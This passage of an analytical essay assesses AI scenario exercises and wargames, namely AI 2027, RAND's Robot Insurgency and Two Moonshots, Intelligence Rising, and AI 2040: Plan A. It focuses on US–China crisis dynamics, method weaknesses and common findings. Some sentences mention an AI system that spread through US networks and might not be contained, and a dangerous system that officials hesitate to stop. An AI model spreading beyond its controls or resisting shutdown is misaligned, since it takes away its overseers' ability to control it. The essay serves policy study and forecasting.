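A vivid story can also persuade people by feeling more likely than it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for accuracy and did not intend to urge anyone to act, but they had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite the text in an engaging style. Such a story may even change what happens. An American official who reads about Chinese spies stealing a model might demand better security, which would be useful in most futures, but might also conclude that a race has started and that America has to win it.

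The absence of Chinese participants may be the most serious weakness for questions about US–China relations. The officials in Robot Insurgency were American, and so were most of the institutions involved. Such a group relies on American ideas about Beijing when it discusses what Beijing would do. A Chinese official might expect Washington to blame China for the attack whatever the evidence, and might put forces on alert before anyone called, but a group with nobody representing China could not discover this.

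Defenders of scenario exercises have reasonable answers to some of the criticisms. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects a real war to follow the script. They argue that writing down concrete events shows how one development affects another and lets people check later who was right.

They can also cite a scenario Kokotajlo published in August 2021, which anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports more than a year before Washington imposed them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the older piece now reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That is a co-author's opinion, since Astral Codex Ten is Alexander's blog. Selection also flatters the scenario, because few people remember the ones from 2021 that turned out to be wrong. Still, it made a specific and correct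 prediction about US–China policy.

RAND makes a more modest case for its crisis games. Predd and colleagues expect the US government to make much of its AI policy in response to crises, because the effects of advanced AI are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. Rehearsing a crisis shows what the government would need in a real one. RAND's Rich Girven describes the games as a source of structured feedback in a field still largely speculative.

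This is a good defence of the lists of missing capabilities, because an official can check whether the United States has a secure line to Beijing without believing that robots will attack Los Angeles. Claims about how leaders would behave are harder to defend this way and need many more games to support them.

Researchers could test the effect of calmer relations by randomly assigning groups to play the same crisis set soon after either a successful summit or a breakdown in talks. Suppose half the groups in the summit version would call Beijing before retaliating, compared with a quarter in the other version. Researchers would need about 58 games of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, or nearly 1,400 people at a dozen players per game. RAND's four games could have detected only an enormous effect. RAND plans to repeat Robot Insurgency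 with some changes, such as giving players a quick way to identify the attacker.

### Where different designs agree

Several findings recur in exercises with quite different rules. One is that beliefs about the rival strongly influence decisions. In Robot Insurgency, whom players suspected of the attack determined how they responded. In Two Moonshots, the earlier RAND exercise by Predd and colleagues, players' choices depended partly on how decisive they believed AGI would be. The committee in *AI 2027* hesitates to stop a dangerous system mainly because it fears what China would do with the extra time.

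The exercises also suggest that cooperation is hard to improvise. RAND's players wanted a channel to Beijing that should have been set up beforehand. In *AI 2027*, Washington has no interest in talks while it is ahead, and when it later considers a deal, neither side is convinced the other would keep it. Teams in Intelligence Rising reached agreements but struggled to maintain them. These difficulties are a good reason to build channels and inspection methods early, even for someone who doubts the rest of these scenarios.

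Poor security is another recurring danger. Spies steal a model in *AI 2027*, facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw how much cybersecurity mattered, and RAND's players doubted that the United States could contain an AI system that had spread through its networks. The real break-ins of 2026 are stronger evidence of this danger than any of the games.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people involved share colleagues and reading and so are likely to share some mistakes. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, ranks first on the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Another co-author, Romeo Dean, was a fellow at IAPS, which proposed the two designs for an incident channel.

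The exercises differ most on whether a deal between the two countries can succeed. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the team thinks governments should do. Rodriguez and Cox write that in this scenario the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement by AI, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment. Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo wants them to be transparent about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

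Diplomats fail in both endings of *AI 2027* and succeed in *Plan A*, which is by the same team. The outcomes differ because *AI 2027* was a forecast and *Plan A* is a recommendation. Comparing them can help a negotiator see what would have to change, such as how early talks begin and how much companies disclose, but not how likely the two governments are to make those changes.

Assumptions about the speed of AI progress and about China's priorities are nearly as important. If AI systems took ten years to go from automating code to superintelligence, a two-month lead would matter very little, and the committee in *AI 2027* would have time to stop and investigate. If the Chinese government continues to care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building superintelligence first, it may never create the nationalised research programme.
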